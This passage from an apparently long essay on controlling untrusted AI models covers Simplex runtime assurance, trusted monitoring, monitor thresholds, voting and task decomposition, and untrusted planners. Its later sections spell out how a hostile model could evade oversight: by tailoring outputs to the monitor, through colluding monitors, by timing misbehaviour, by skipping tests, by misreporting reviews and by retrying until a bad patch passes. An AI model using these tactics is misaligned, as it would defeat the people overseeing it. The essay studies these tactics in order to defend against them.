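Designs also differ in when they hand control back. In the traditional design, the safe controller keeps control permanently after a takeover, which is safe but ends the mission. Phan and colleagues return control once a simulation predicts no new takeover within a set number of steps, or once the machine is far enough from the edge of the region. This choice affects how often control changes hands but not safety, because the switching rule still checks every command.

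### Black-Box Simplex

Proving in advance that a safe controller works is difficult for many machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks while the machine is running. In their design, nobody has to verify either controller, and both can make mistakes. Only the component that checks their proposals has to be correct. Each step works as follows:

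1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a whole sequence of commands that starts with that one. The sequence should end in a state where the machine can safely remain for ever. For example, a drone could land, or a group of aircraft could fly in circles that do not cross.
3. The checker simulates the sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout and can remain safe afterwards, the checker stores this sequence in place of the old one.
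4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence and removes it from the list.

If a new sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine keeps using the old one. So if it starts with a checked way to reach safety, it always has one. The proof is the same as before, with the stored sequence in place of the safe controller.

This proof would also hold for a checker that rejected every new sequence, but the machine would then follow its first backup plan forever and get nothing done. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about what they call transparency. The advanced controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe sequence. All three components must work well for the system to be useful, but safety depends only on the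 checker and its model of the machine.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two sets of simulations. In the first, robots started around a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to reach the opposite side, so their paths met in the middle. The researchers made the controllers unreliable by cutting short the calculations behind their commands. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller at one point proposed a sequence in which two robots' paths would cross. The checker rejected it, and the stored sequence kept the robots apart. In a harder run with 12 robots, the checker rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

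The second set used a detailed model of the F-16. The aircraft started around a circle up to 90,000 feet across, and the advanced controller steered them towards the middle. The backup controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft at a time. The checker required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

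| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the original system | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Two aircraft collide | 1,500.5 feet |

The original system let the neural networks steer the aircraft without the checker. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the original system pushed the aircraft much further off their routes, while Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as the 1,500-foot limit required. With 15 aircraft, Black-Box Simplex produced something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

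These were simulations, so the checker did not have to handle worn parts or faulty sensors. In a separate test with seven robots, the researchers allowed for sensor errors or small disturbances by calculating every position the robots might reach, which took about two milliseconds. Aircraft need more computation. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If a computer simulated 15 aircraft one after another at that speed, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between commands. A real system would probably need faster or parallel computers. If the checks finished too late, the aircraft would still be safe, but they would have to follow their backup plan.

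### A rover in a corridor

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on real machines in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In one experiment, a neural network drove a rover along a corridor about 20 metres long. The network ran in one virtual machine (a sealed-off part of the computer) and the safety monitor ran in another. The monitor's virtual machine also handled the laser distance sensor and the motors, so the network could reach the motors only through the monitor.

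The monitor divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person restarted it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the interval between sensor readings. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

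This is encouraging evidence about isolation, but the attack was mild. It only made the network drive faster, whereas a hostile controller could look for weaknesses in the zones. For example, the researchers made the side zones smaller than they otherwise would have, because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only about two metres wide.

Another experiment, in which a motor kept a pendulum balanced upright, shows how practical limits can weaken a proof. The monitor checked only whether the pendulum was currently in the recoverable region, not whether the next command would keep it there. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires predicting the effect of the next command. They omitted this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious, and the omission never caused a failure in their tests. Those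 results are reasonable evidence that the simpler check works for a network that makes ordinary mistakes, but a hostile controller could deliberately choose a command that takes the pendulum from inside the region to beyond recovery in one step.

### From aircraft to patches

Trusted monitoring has parts that correspond to those of Simplex. In the login example, they line up like this:

| Part | In an aircraft or rover | In the login program |
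|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | A pilot or neural network | The untrusted model that writes the patch |
| Monitor | Code that reads position and speed | The trusted model that reads the patch |
| Switching rule | Would the machine still be recoverable? | Does the patch look too suspicious? |
| Safe controller | Brake or pull up | Discard the patch or call the engineer |

The last row is the easiest to carry over. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a "safe-halt path", in which the system takes no action, gives a short explanation and immediately calls a person. Halting is often easier for software than for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air, but it can still do harm. If the program discards the patch, the login page will keep letting people in without a password. If an agent halts halfway through moving a customer database, some records may be in the old system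 and the rest in the new one. The designer therefore has to work out a safe way to stop for each kind of job.

Trusted editing resembles another method that Hobbs and colleagues describe, in which a filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. Given the advanced controller's command *u*₀, the filter selects the safe command *u* that minimizes the squared distance ‖*u* − *u*₀‖². If the controller commands a 10-degree turn when only turns of up to 7 degrees are safe, the filter turns the machine by 7 degrees. A trusted model that edits a patch is meant to make a similar correction, but it has no formula for the closest harmless patch, so it might remove a line that the repair needs or leave in one that does damage.

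*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a broad survey, reports that trusted monitoring is partly effective against subtle sabotage and that trusted editing significantly increases safety.

The Simplex proof applies to neither technique, mainly because an aircraft has a measurable safe region and a program or a report usually doesn't. Engineers can calculate from altitude, speed and a map of the ground whether an F-16 can still pull up, but no similar set of measurements shows whether a patch is safe.

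Simple code can enforce some limits because they are measurable. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) uses the example of a system that may spend at most $100,000. Code can keep a running total and refuse any purchase that would exceed the cap. But it has to apply the cap to the whole system. Suppose two agents have already spent $70,000 between them. Each checks the total, finds $30,000 left, and spends $20,000 at the same moment as the other. Either purchase alone would stay within the cap, but together they bring the total to $110,000. One component therefore has to approve purchases one at a time.

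For most other qualities of a text or program, the check is a judgement that may be wrong. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a way to vet agents' changes to cloud systems, notes that Simplex-style protections usually enforce formal limits on a machine's state. A check on meaning gives only a probability, and its accuracy depends on how well people have calibrated it. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn that setting a threshold from test results does not make the threshold a formal guarantee. *ADMITBench* (2026), which evaluates language models' advice to industrial operators, borrows the separation between adviser and checker but explicitly claims none of the formal guarantees. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), how to adapt such methods to language-model agents is still an open question.

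The effects of a patch are also harder to predict than the rover's movements. The rover's monitor needs to predict only half a second ahead, using the laws of motion. A patch may do harm months later, when someone enters an unusual name, and no simulation can cover every future input. The nearest equivalent to a recoverable command is probably an action that the company can undo. The company can restore yesterday's login page from a copy, but it can't take back customer data that has been sent outside. A designer could therefore use a light check for reversible actions and a much stricter one for irreversible ones.

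A third difference is that the rover's monitor gets its information from a laser, while a trusted model has to judge a patch from text that the untrusted model wrote. The laser measures the distance to the wall directly, and the neural network can change that distance only by driving. The Simplex proof covers a hostile controller partly because the monitor does not rely on information from the controller.

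This difference also affects training. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty for every command that would leave the recoverable region. In a test with an inverted pendulum, the trained networks proposed no such command from any of 1,000 random starting positions. The penalty worked well because leaving the region was itself dangerous. If developers penalised a model each time a fallible monitor flagged its output, the model might learn to avoid being flagged while still causing harm.

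### How many outputs should people review?

If a monitor can make mistakes, the designer has to decide how suspicious an output must be before a person looks at it.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 10 of which are harmful. The monitor flags 80 per cent of the harmful outputs and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. People then have to review about 208 outputs, of which 8 are harmful and about 200 are harmless (0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8). The other 2 harmful outputs take effect unchecked.

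Only about one flagged output in 26 is harmful, but if people reviewed 208 outputs at random, they would find only 0.2 harmful ones on average. With the monitor, they find about 38 times as many harmful outputs for the same number of reviews. False alarms are common mostly because harmful outputs are rare, so even a small percentage of the 9,990 harmless outputs is much larger than the 10 harmful ones.

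A designer can usually change the threshold at which the monitor flags an output. The table below gives plausible figures for three thresholds, assuming each review takes six minutes.

| Setting | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Outputs to review | Review time | Harmful outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 0.2% | 25 | 2.5 hours | 5 |
| Middle | 80% | 2% | 208 | 21 hours | 2 |
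| Strict | 90% | 10% | 1,008 | 101 hours | 1 |

The middle setting takes about 18 more hours than the lenient one and catches three more harmful outputs. The strict setting takes another 80 hours and catches one more. Those 80 hours could be well worth spending if the harmful output would empty a bank account, but not if it would put a wrong date in a newsletter.

The company could save the review time by discarding everything the monitor flags. In the middle setting, it would lose about 200 good outputs, or 2 per cent of the total. The share of value lost might be higher, because the flagged outputs could include the most unusual and valuable ones.

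The figures also assume that reviewers never make a mistake. If they recognise only three in four of the harmful outputs they see, they will stop 6 of the 10 in the middle setting instead of 8. Reviewers who see 25 harmless outputs for every harmful one may also start to approve outputs without much thought.

The 80 per cent catch rate would also be too high if a hostile model tailored its outputs to the monitor. If the monitor then caught only 30 per cent of the harmful outputs, it would flag about 203 outputs instead of 208. The reviewers' workload would barely change, so they could not tell from it that seven harmful outputs were getting through.

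Engineers face the same choice where the dangers can be measured. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false "fly-up" (an automatic climb when no collision was imminent) would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off and so lose all its protection. The designers therefore ranked the requirements "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". To set a limit on nuisance fly-ups, they asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, a fly-up doesn't count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a collision. For low flying, pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins, which gives them less protection.

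How readily a supervisor should intervene depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign that someone is in the way. An unnecessary reopening delays people by a few seconds, and they can nearly always take the stairs instead.

### Can several imperfect monitors do better?

A trusted monitor will sometimes be wrong, especially when it is much less capable than the model it checks. The usual remedy is to combine several checks, so that one catches what another misses. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that no single layer of checking is adequate for agents, however well built, partly because nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail.

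Two monitors, each with the middle setting's error rates, can catch more harmful outputs than a single monitor at the strict setting, with fewer reviews. An output goes to review if either monitor flags it. If their errors are independent, both will miss a harmful output only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Together they catch 9.6 of the 10 harmful outputs on average, and people review about 405 outputs. The single strict monitor catches 9 and requires more than 1,000 reviews.

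The result depends heavily on the monitors making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that the second monitor recognises only one in ten of the harmful outputs that the first one misses. The pair then catches 8.2 harmful outputs on average, hardly more than one monitor alone. If their false alarms are still independent, people have to review about 404 outputs, nearly twice as many as with one monitor.

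Checks fail together when they share a weakness. Two monitors may have learned from the same data, rely on the same faulty record, or both read a patch without running it. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that a second model reviewing the first one's work often shares its blind spots. They work for a company that has built an alternative, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But they also cite experience with digital controls in nuclear power, where the main worry about backup systems is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

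The login program already fits this advice to some extent, because its static analyser, tests, trusted model and engineer are likely to fail in different ways. All of them could still miss a fault that appears only on a rare input.

Unlike random errors, a hostile model can make differently designed checks fail together by choosing an output that falls into a gap they all share. Shah and colleagues warn that AI monitors might also collude with the model they watch. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not help much, since they might all collude. A test suite or a spending cap can't collude, but each covers only what its author thought to check.

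Several checks can also require conflicting actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to enter a no-fly zone. One design gives priority to the most serious danger, so it avoids the ground and may cross the boundary. Another combines the two systems and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both, which can give better results but costs much more to develop. A software team would face a similar choice if one check required an agent to stop at once and another required it to finish moving the database first.

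A team can measure how much its monitors' failures overlap by planting harmful outputs and counting how many get past every monitor. Suppose it plants 100, and each of two monitors misses 20. If their errors are independent, about 4 outputs should get past both. If 15 get past both, the second monitor adds little, even though its own score is as good as the first's. The planted outputs have to resemble what a hostile model would produce, which the team can only guess.

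## Does splitting work into small subtasks make it reliable, and does it make it safe?

A designer can also make mistakes rarer before any monitor checks the work, by giving the model very small subtasks and having it do each one several times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea nearly to its limit. Its system, MAKER, used a small language model to solve a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake.

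### A million moves without a mistake

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. It has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

Meyerson and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which the best models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number of disks rose. A model that makes even one mistake in a thousand moves has practically no chance of getting a million right in a row.

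MAKER's orchestrator is fixed code that makes a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, the last move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move was with a different disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The call returns a move and the new position, which the code passes to the next call. No call includes the earlier history, so the input doesn't grow as the run continues. In one long conversation, the model would read more and more of its own past output, which tends to cause mistakes.

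The second part of MAKER is voting. The code asks the model for the same move repeatedly, counting identical answers as votes, until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. This takes *k* calls if all the answers match and more if they don't.

In the third part, the code discards any answer that breaks the required format or runs past 750 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), and asks again. Long answers turned out to be a sign of confusion. About one in a thousand answers of ordinary length contained a mistake, compared with about one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens. At move 539,011, for example, one answer overlooked that disk 2 was underneath disk 1. The model therefore found three legal moves when, under the strategy, there should have been only one, and it kept repeating its reasoning until it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens.

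Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on a sample of moves and estimated what the whole job would cost with each. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest mistakes and gpt-4.1-nano had the cheapest tokens, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest estimated total cost. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but the service that ran it was less reliable. The team therefore used gpt-4.1-mini with *k* = 3.

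All 1,048,575 moves were correct. Each move needed at least three votes, so the run took at least 3,145,725 model calls. The shortest answers were about 256 tokens long, so the run produced at least 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini over the other commercial models saved thousands of dollars. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, because few moves needed more.

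### How voting removes random mistakes

Let *p* be the chance that one answer is right. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong answer is the same wrong answer. The chance that the vote picks the right move is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The formula is easier to see with odds. If *p* is 0.9, the odds that a single vote is right are 9 to 1. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence where the right answer wins gives a sequence where the wrong answer wins by the same margin. Votes that cancel out are equally likely in both sequences, so only the *k* votes of the final lead make a difference, and the first sequence is 9ᵏ times as likely as the second. The odds that the vote picks the right answer are therefore 9ᵏ to 1.

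Raising this chance to the power of a million gives the chance of finishing a million-step job without mistakes, as the table shows for *p* = 0.9.

| Required lead (*k*) | Chance that one step is right | Chance of a million right steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Practically zero | 1 |
| 3 | 99.86% | Practically zero | 3.7 |
| 6 | 99.9998% | 15% | 7.5 |
| 7 | 99.99998% | 81% | 8.75 |
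| 8 | 99.999998% | 98% | 10 |

Raising the required lead, *k*, from 7 to 8 votes takes about 14 per cent more calls and makes success nearly certain instead of likely. Each extra vote lets the system handle about nine times as many steps with the same reliability, so the required lead grows very slowly as jobs get longer. A better model needs a smaller lead. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of 2 would give the 20-disk puzzle about a 35 per cent chance of success, and a lead of 3 would give it 99.9 per cent.

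The steps have to be small because votes add up only when the answers match. If each call made 100 moves with a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, only about one answer in 38,000 would be entirely correct, and nearly all the wrong ones would differ from each other. The job would then cost about 34,000 times as much as it does with one move per call at the same *k*, according to the researchers' cost formula.

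The formula also assumes that *p* is the same at every step, that the answers are independent, and that *p* is above one half. Voting favours the answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time at one step and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, voting with *k* = 7 picks the right answer only about 6 per cent of the time, and a larger *k* lowers that further.

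### Someone has to know the steps

The researchers wrote the strategy into every prompt. They say MAKER tests whether models can carry out a plan ("execution"), not whether they can devise one ("insight"). They also assume that someone has already defined what counts as a step.

A plan can be wrong even if every step follows it. The strategy in MAKER's prompts works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, a system that followed the same instructions correctly would make more than two million moves and finish with the tower on the second peg instead of the target peg, even if the votes at every step were unanimous.

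For many jobs, such as repairing an unfamiliar login page, most of the work is figuring out the steps. Developers can split such a job into broad stages, such as finding the fault and then writing the patch, but each stage is far larger than a move in a puzzle, and nobody can predict how often a model will get it right.

Voting is also harder on such jobs, because MAKER counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly, and two good patches for one bug rarely match line by line. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether two answers are equivalent. That model's mistakes would then affect the votes it counted.

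They made a first attempt at letting the model do the splitting, using multiplication of large numbers. In some calls the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and in others it voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. This is promising, but people already know how to break up multiplication, and a calculator can check the answer. Letting the model choose the steps is also a bigger concession when the model is untrusted.

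So far, MAKER offers little for a task nobody knows how to split. Its result applies most directly to long, uniform work with a known procedure and one right answer per step. Ordinary code can often do such work by itself, and a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but say they use the puzzle to study how systems built on language models cope with more and more steps.

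### Independent workers, same mistakes

MAKER's errors were nearly but not fully independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, however, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the first disk listed on one peg, disk 14, as the top one and moved disk 13 to that peg, although disk 2 was on top. The two answers listed the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate candidates.

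Both positions break the rules of the puzzle. A few lines of code that check that no disk rests on a smaller one would have rejected them, but MAKER's code checked only the format and whether all 20 disks were present. Where a programmer can write such a check, it protects better than a vote because it doesn't depend on how often the model makes the mistake.

Discarding long or badly formatted answers also reduced shared errors, in which separate votes are wrong on the same move. If each vote had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the first two votes would both be wrong on only about one move in the whole run. The researchers found many more such moves when they accepted long answers and used software to repair faulty formatting, and fewer when they discarded those answers.

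On other tasks, models repeat the same mistakes far more often. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on saved web pages about nine chemicals, asking ten times per page for the chemical's official hazard statements. On the seven chemicals with two or more statements, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, all on one chemical. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, failed in 30 of 70, getting the same three chemicals wrong every time. Asking Gemini or Qwen again would seldom have helped, but both were set to answer with as little randomness as possible, which encourages repetition.

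A vote among the three different models failed in 1 of the 70 runs, far fewer than Qwen, but the best model on its own failed in none. Nine chemicals are too few to show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable, and the study covers only accidental misreading. It shows most clearly that voting protects a designer who doesn't know which model is worst.

Tunctürk and colleagues also point out two faults that extra voters can't fix. The first is in the voting software itself. They estimate that if it failed 5 per cent of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. The second is an error in an earlier step. If that step fetched the page for the wrong chemical, all three models could read the page perfectly and agree on the wrong answer. MAKER has the same weakness, since each call starts from a position that an earlier call wrote.

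Engineers had hoped to avoid shared mistakes through N-version programming. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce.

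Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether versions of the same program fail independently. They collected 27 versions, and according to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, each went through a million automated tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions, which came from two universities, were extremely reliable individually. But several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For this program, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

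Versions of a program written by people who never speak to each other can still fail together if some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that each version has its own 50 per cent chance of failing on it, and that no version fails on anything else. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in 4 million. Instead, they fail together on one in 4,000, a thousand times as often. A two-out-of-three vote fails on half of the hard inputs, just as a single version does, so it is no more reliable.

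*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends using a range of models and prompts wherever agents vote. It also recommends keeping each agent from seeing the others' answers until it has given its own, because agents can drift towards the first answer. These sensible measures take little effort and stop agents from copying one another, but the agents may still all get a hard input wrong.

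Mathematical guarantees for groups of agents may leave out shared errors. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) proves how overlapping checks can fill in answers that some agents failed to give. For example, a passing test of four steps together certifies all four, even if nobody managed to check them individually. If the test fails, it identifies the faulty step only when the other three are known to be right. The theory assumes that an agent gives either a true answer or none, and Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that it does not cover confidently wrong answers or correlated failures. Those are the failures to expect from a model that works against its users.

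### Three workers running on one model

Copies of a model can share a goal as well as a blind spot. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes rules for an economy of AI agents with many different owners. One safeguard gives the same task to three workers and accepts a result if two of them agree. The paper calculates how much protection is lost when workers share a goal.

Let *q* be the chance that an honest worker notices a subtly manipulated result, and let *m* be the number of honest workers. The correlation ρ runs from 0, when their judgements are independent, to 1, when they are always identical. The chance that at least one worker notices is

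1 − [ρ(1 − *q*) + (1 − ρ)(1 − *q*)ᵐ]

The first term in the brackets covers cases in which the workers act as one and miss the manipulation, and the second covers cases in which they each miss it independently. With *q* = 0.5, three independent workers have an 87.5 per cent chance of catching the manipulation. At a correlation of 0.5 the chance is about 69 per cent, and at a correlation of 1 it is 50 per cent, so the second and third workers add nothing. When Ruan and Zhang also allow for some workers colluding, the chance falls from 80.5 per cent with independent workers to 48 per cent with identical ones.

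Ruan and Zhang warn that the correlation would approach 1 if one compromised model ran all the redundant workers. But the figure of 50 per cent is still calculated as if the workers were honest judges who happen to miss the same things. If the model is hostile, all three workers collude, and under Ruan and Zhang's voting formula the chance of detection is zero once colluding workers hold the majority. Zero is the more appropriate figure for a model that designers assume might act against them.

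A shared model also makes a hostile majority more likely. Ruan and Zhang assume that each worker independently has a 12 per cent chance of being willing to collude. Two or more of the three would then be willing about 4 per cent of the time. If all three run on one model, they are either all willing or all unwilling, so the chance of a hostile majority rises to 12 per cent. Using seven workers would lower the chance to about 0.5 per cent if they were independent, but would leave it at 12 per cent if they all ran on one model.

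These numbers all follow from assumed probabilities. Ruan and Zhang have not tested the safeguard directly against a compromised model, so the calculation shows how the protection depends on independence, but not how much protection a real system has.

The same reasoning applies to MAKER, which used gpt-4.1-mini for every vote. If a hostile model gave the same harmful answer each time, the vote would end after three calls, much sooner than it did at move 10,241, where the model was confused but not hostile. Quick agreement is therefore no sign that an answer is safe. Voting does restrict a hostile model a little, because it has to misbehave consistently to win, and an investigator can reproduce consistent misbehaviour more easily.

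A stronger arrangement would require a trusted model to agree with the untrusted one at each step. This is a form of trusted monitoring, and it works only if the trusted model can judge the step. When steps are as small as MAKER's, a trusted model may be able to do them all, which would make the untrusted model unnecessary. Meyerson and colleagues count the use of small models as a safety benefit, because they are less likely to have the dangerous abilities of large ones. This may be the most dependable safety benefit of decomposition, but it is limited to work that splits this finely. The steps that still need a stronger model are likely to be the hardest for a weaker model to check.

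### What a model can work out from one subtask

Meyerson and colleagues expect further safety benefits from showing each call only what its own step requires. They argue that a model with strict limits on what it can see and affect is easier to isolate and audit, and that separate calls have much less opportunity to collude. These expectations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them, because nobody instructed or trained the model to do harm.

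MAKER's prompts did not conceal the purpose of the work either. Every call received the goal, which was to move the whole stack to the third peg, and the strategy for doing so. The code withheld the history, the other votes and any memory of earlier calls.

Limiting what a model can see and control gives some protection if the model is hostile. A plan with several stages is harder to carry out if the model can't remember the first stage, learn whether it worked or choose when the next one starts. Giving the model only the information it needs for each subtask also follows the principle of least privilege, because the model can't leak information it never receives.

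But a model can infer a lot from a small piece of work. In the Towers of Hanoi, each position in the shortest solution occurs exactly once, so a model could work out from the disks how many moves have been made. A sufficiently capable model could use this to behave well until the halfway point and then misbehave. In the login program, a function that compares a stored password with a typed one is obviously part of a login page, even if the prompt doesn't say so. Variable names, comments and coding style might also suggest which company wrote the code.

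A designer could remove these clues by renaming the variables and deleting the comments, but the model would probably write worse code, because good programmers rely on knowing what a function is for. Narrow context therefore makes the model somewhat less useful unless, as in MAKER, the step needs no other information.

A model can also do some kinds of harm while seeing only one subtask. Suppose training has given a model a tendency to leave a security gap whenever it writes code that checks permissions. It can do this within a single function, without remembering earlier calls or knowing the larger plan. Splitting the work may even give it more opportunities, because every permission check in the program becomes a separate subtask.

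A direct test would use a model that a red team has trained to cause harm. Researchers would give it the same job twice, once whole and once split into subtasks, with the same checks both times, and compare how often harm got through. Neither MAKER nor AgentCity makes that comparison, so it is still unknown how much narrow context helps against a deliberately hostile model, if it helps at all.

### When harmless parts make a harmful whole

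Checking each part separately can miss harm that exists only in the combination. Suppose one model call writes a rule that lets test accounts log in without a password, which is common while a page is under development. Another call writes the settings for the public website and leaves test accounts switched on. Together, the rule and the settings let strangers log in, but a reviewer who saw only one of them could reasonably approve it.

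Two calls to an honest model could produce this fault by accident. A hostile model could produce it on purpose, even without communication between the calls, if it tended to choose the riskier of two acceptable options, and no single choice would look suspicious.

Reviewing the combinations takes much more work than reviewing the parts. Twenty parts make 190 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500, which is too many to review even before counting faults that involve three parts at once. A designer can instead test the assembled program, for example by trying to log in to a copy of the finished website with a test account. The reviewer of the final patch also needs to see more than any of the calls that wrote it, although narrow context may be a good rule for those calls.

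The harmful aim may also belong to the person or program that hands out the subtasks. For example, one call could list the employees who are on holiday next week, a second could look up home addresses, and a third could merge the two lists. The result is a list of houses that are likely to be empty. A model that saw the whole request might refuse it, but the first two subtasks give a model no reason to refuse, and the third may show it only two columns to join. Splitting the work hides the larger aim from honest models as well as hostile ones, which removes a safeguard that depends on the model understanding what it is doing.

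Information-flow control can stop some combinations even if nobody recognises the aim. The code could label addresses and holiday dates when it reads them and refuse to put both into the same output. This rule would prevent the list of empty houses regardless of which model did the work or how it split the task. It would also stop the personnel office from posting a letter to someone on holiday, unless a person approved an exception.

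## What changes when the untrusted model chooses the plan?

In fixed-code orchestration, a programmer assigns the subtasks. If the untrusted model becomes the planner, it assigns them instead, so it can hide the purpose of a job from everyone who works on it, as in the example of the list of empty houses. It also gains several other abilities.

### What an orchestrator controls

An orchestrator holds six powers, and each protection in the login program depended on code holding one of them.

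| Power | Protection that depended on code | What an untrusted model could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing subtasks | The engineer can list the permissions each step needs | Add a step that needs wider access |
| Assigning them | A trusted model reviews the patch | Send the review to a copy of itself |
| Deciding what each worker sees | The reviewer gets the whole patch | Leave the worst change out of the reviewer's copy |
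| Deciding whether checks run | The tests run before every approval | Skip the tests for one patch |
| Combining results | The program reads the verdict and the test results itself | Report an objection as an approval |
| Stopping | The engineer takes over after three failures | Keep trying until a bad patch passes |

The last power can let a harmful patch through even when the checks catch most of them. Suppose the checks catch 80 per cent of harmful patches, a hostile model submits a different one on each attempt, and the results are independent. The chance that at least one gets through in three attempts is about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). In 20 attempts, it is about 99 per cent.

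A model that assigns work also chooses tools, and some of those tools may be unsafe. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of 42,447 add-on "skills" for agents. A hostile planner could do harm by deliberately picking a flawed skill, and the choice would look accidental.

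A designer can give the model some of these powers and withhold others. For example, the model could choose the subtasks while fixed code still determines which checks run, what the final reviewer sees and how many attempts the model gets.

### Degrees of delegation

In the login example, a designer could delegate the plan to five different degrees:

1. **Code fixes everything.** The model drafts a patch when the program calls it and has no say in what happens next.
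2. **The model picks from a menu.** After each result, it chooses one of a few approved steps, such as searching for the fault, drafting a patch or asking the engineer.
3. **The model writes a plan that code checks.** It lists all its steps before any of them run. Code refuses the plan if, say, a patch would reach the website without passing the tests.
4. **The model writes the workflow code.** Tools and people test the program, and then it runs without further changes.
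5. **The model directs freely.** It decides each step as it goes, and only its permissions and a few limits in the harness restrict it.

An engineer can examine every step on a menu but not every sequence of steps the model might choose. With six steps to choose from and five choices in a row, there are 7,776 possible sequences. The engineer therefore has to make each step safe wherever it might occur, or write rules about which steps may follow which.

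In the third and fourth arrangements, the model has to commit to a plan before it sees how the work goes. A hostile model that directs the work freely can wait for a moment when a mistake would do a lot of damage. If it has to submit its plan first, it can only prepare for such a moment by writing a condition into the plan, where a reviewer might notice it.

The details of a design can matter more than its place on the list. A menu that includes "run any command" gives the model more freedom than a checked plan made of narrow steps.

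### Compiled AI

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, describe a system in which a model writes workflow code that then stays fixed. They designed it for repetitive office work, especially in healthcare. A person writes a specification of the workflow. The system supplies tested templates for routine matters such as database connections, and the model writes only the business logic, in functions of 20 to 50 lines. The code then goes through four validation stages:

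1. **Security.** Static analysers look for known weaknesses, such as places where an outsider could insert a command.
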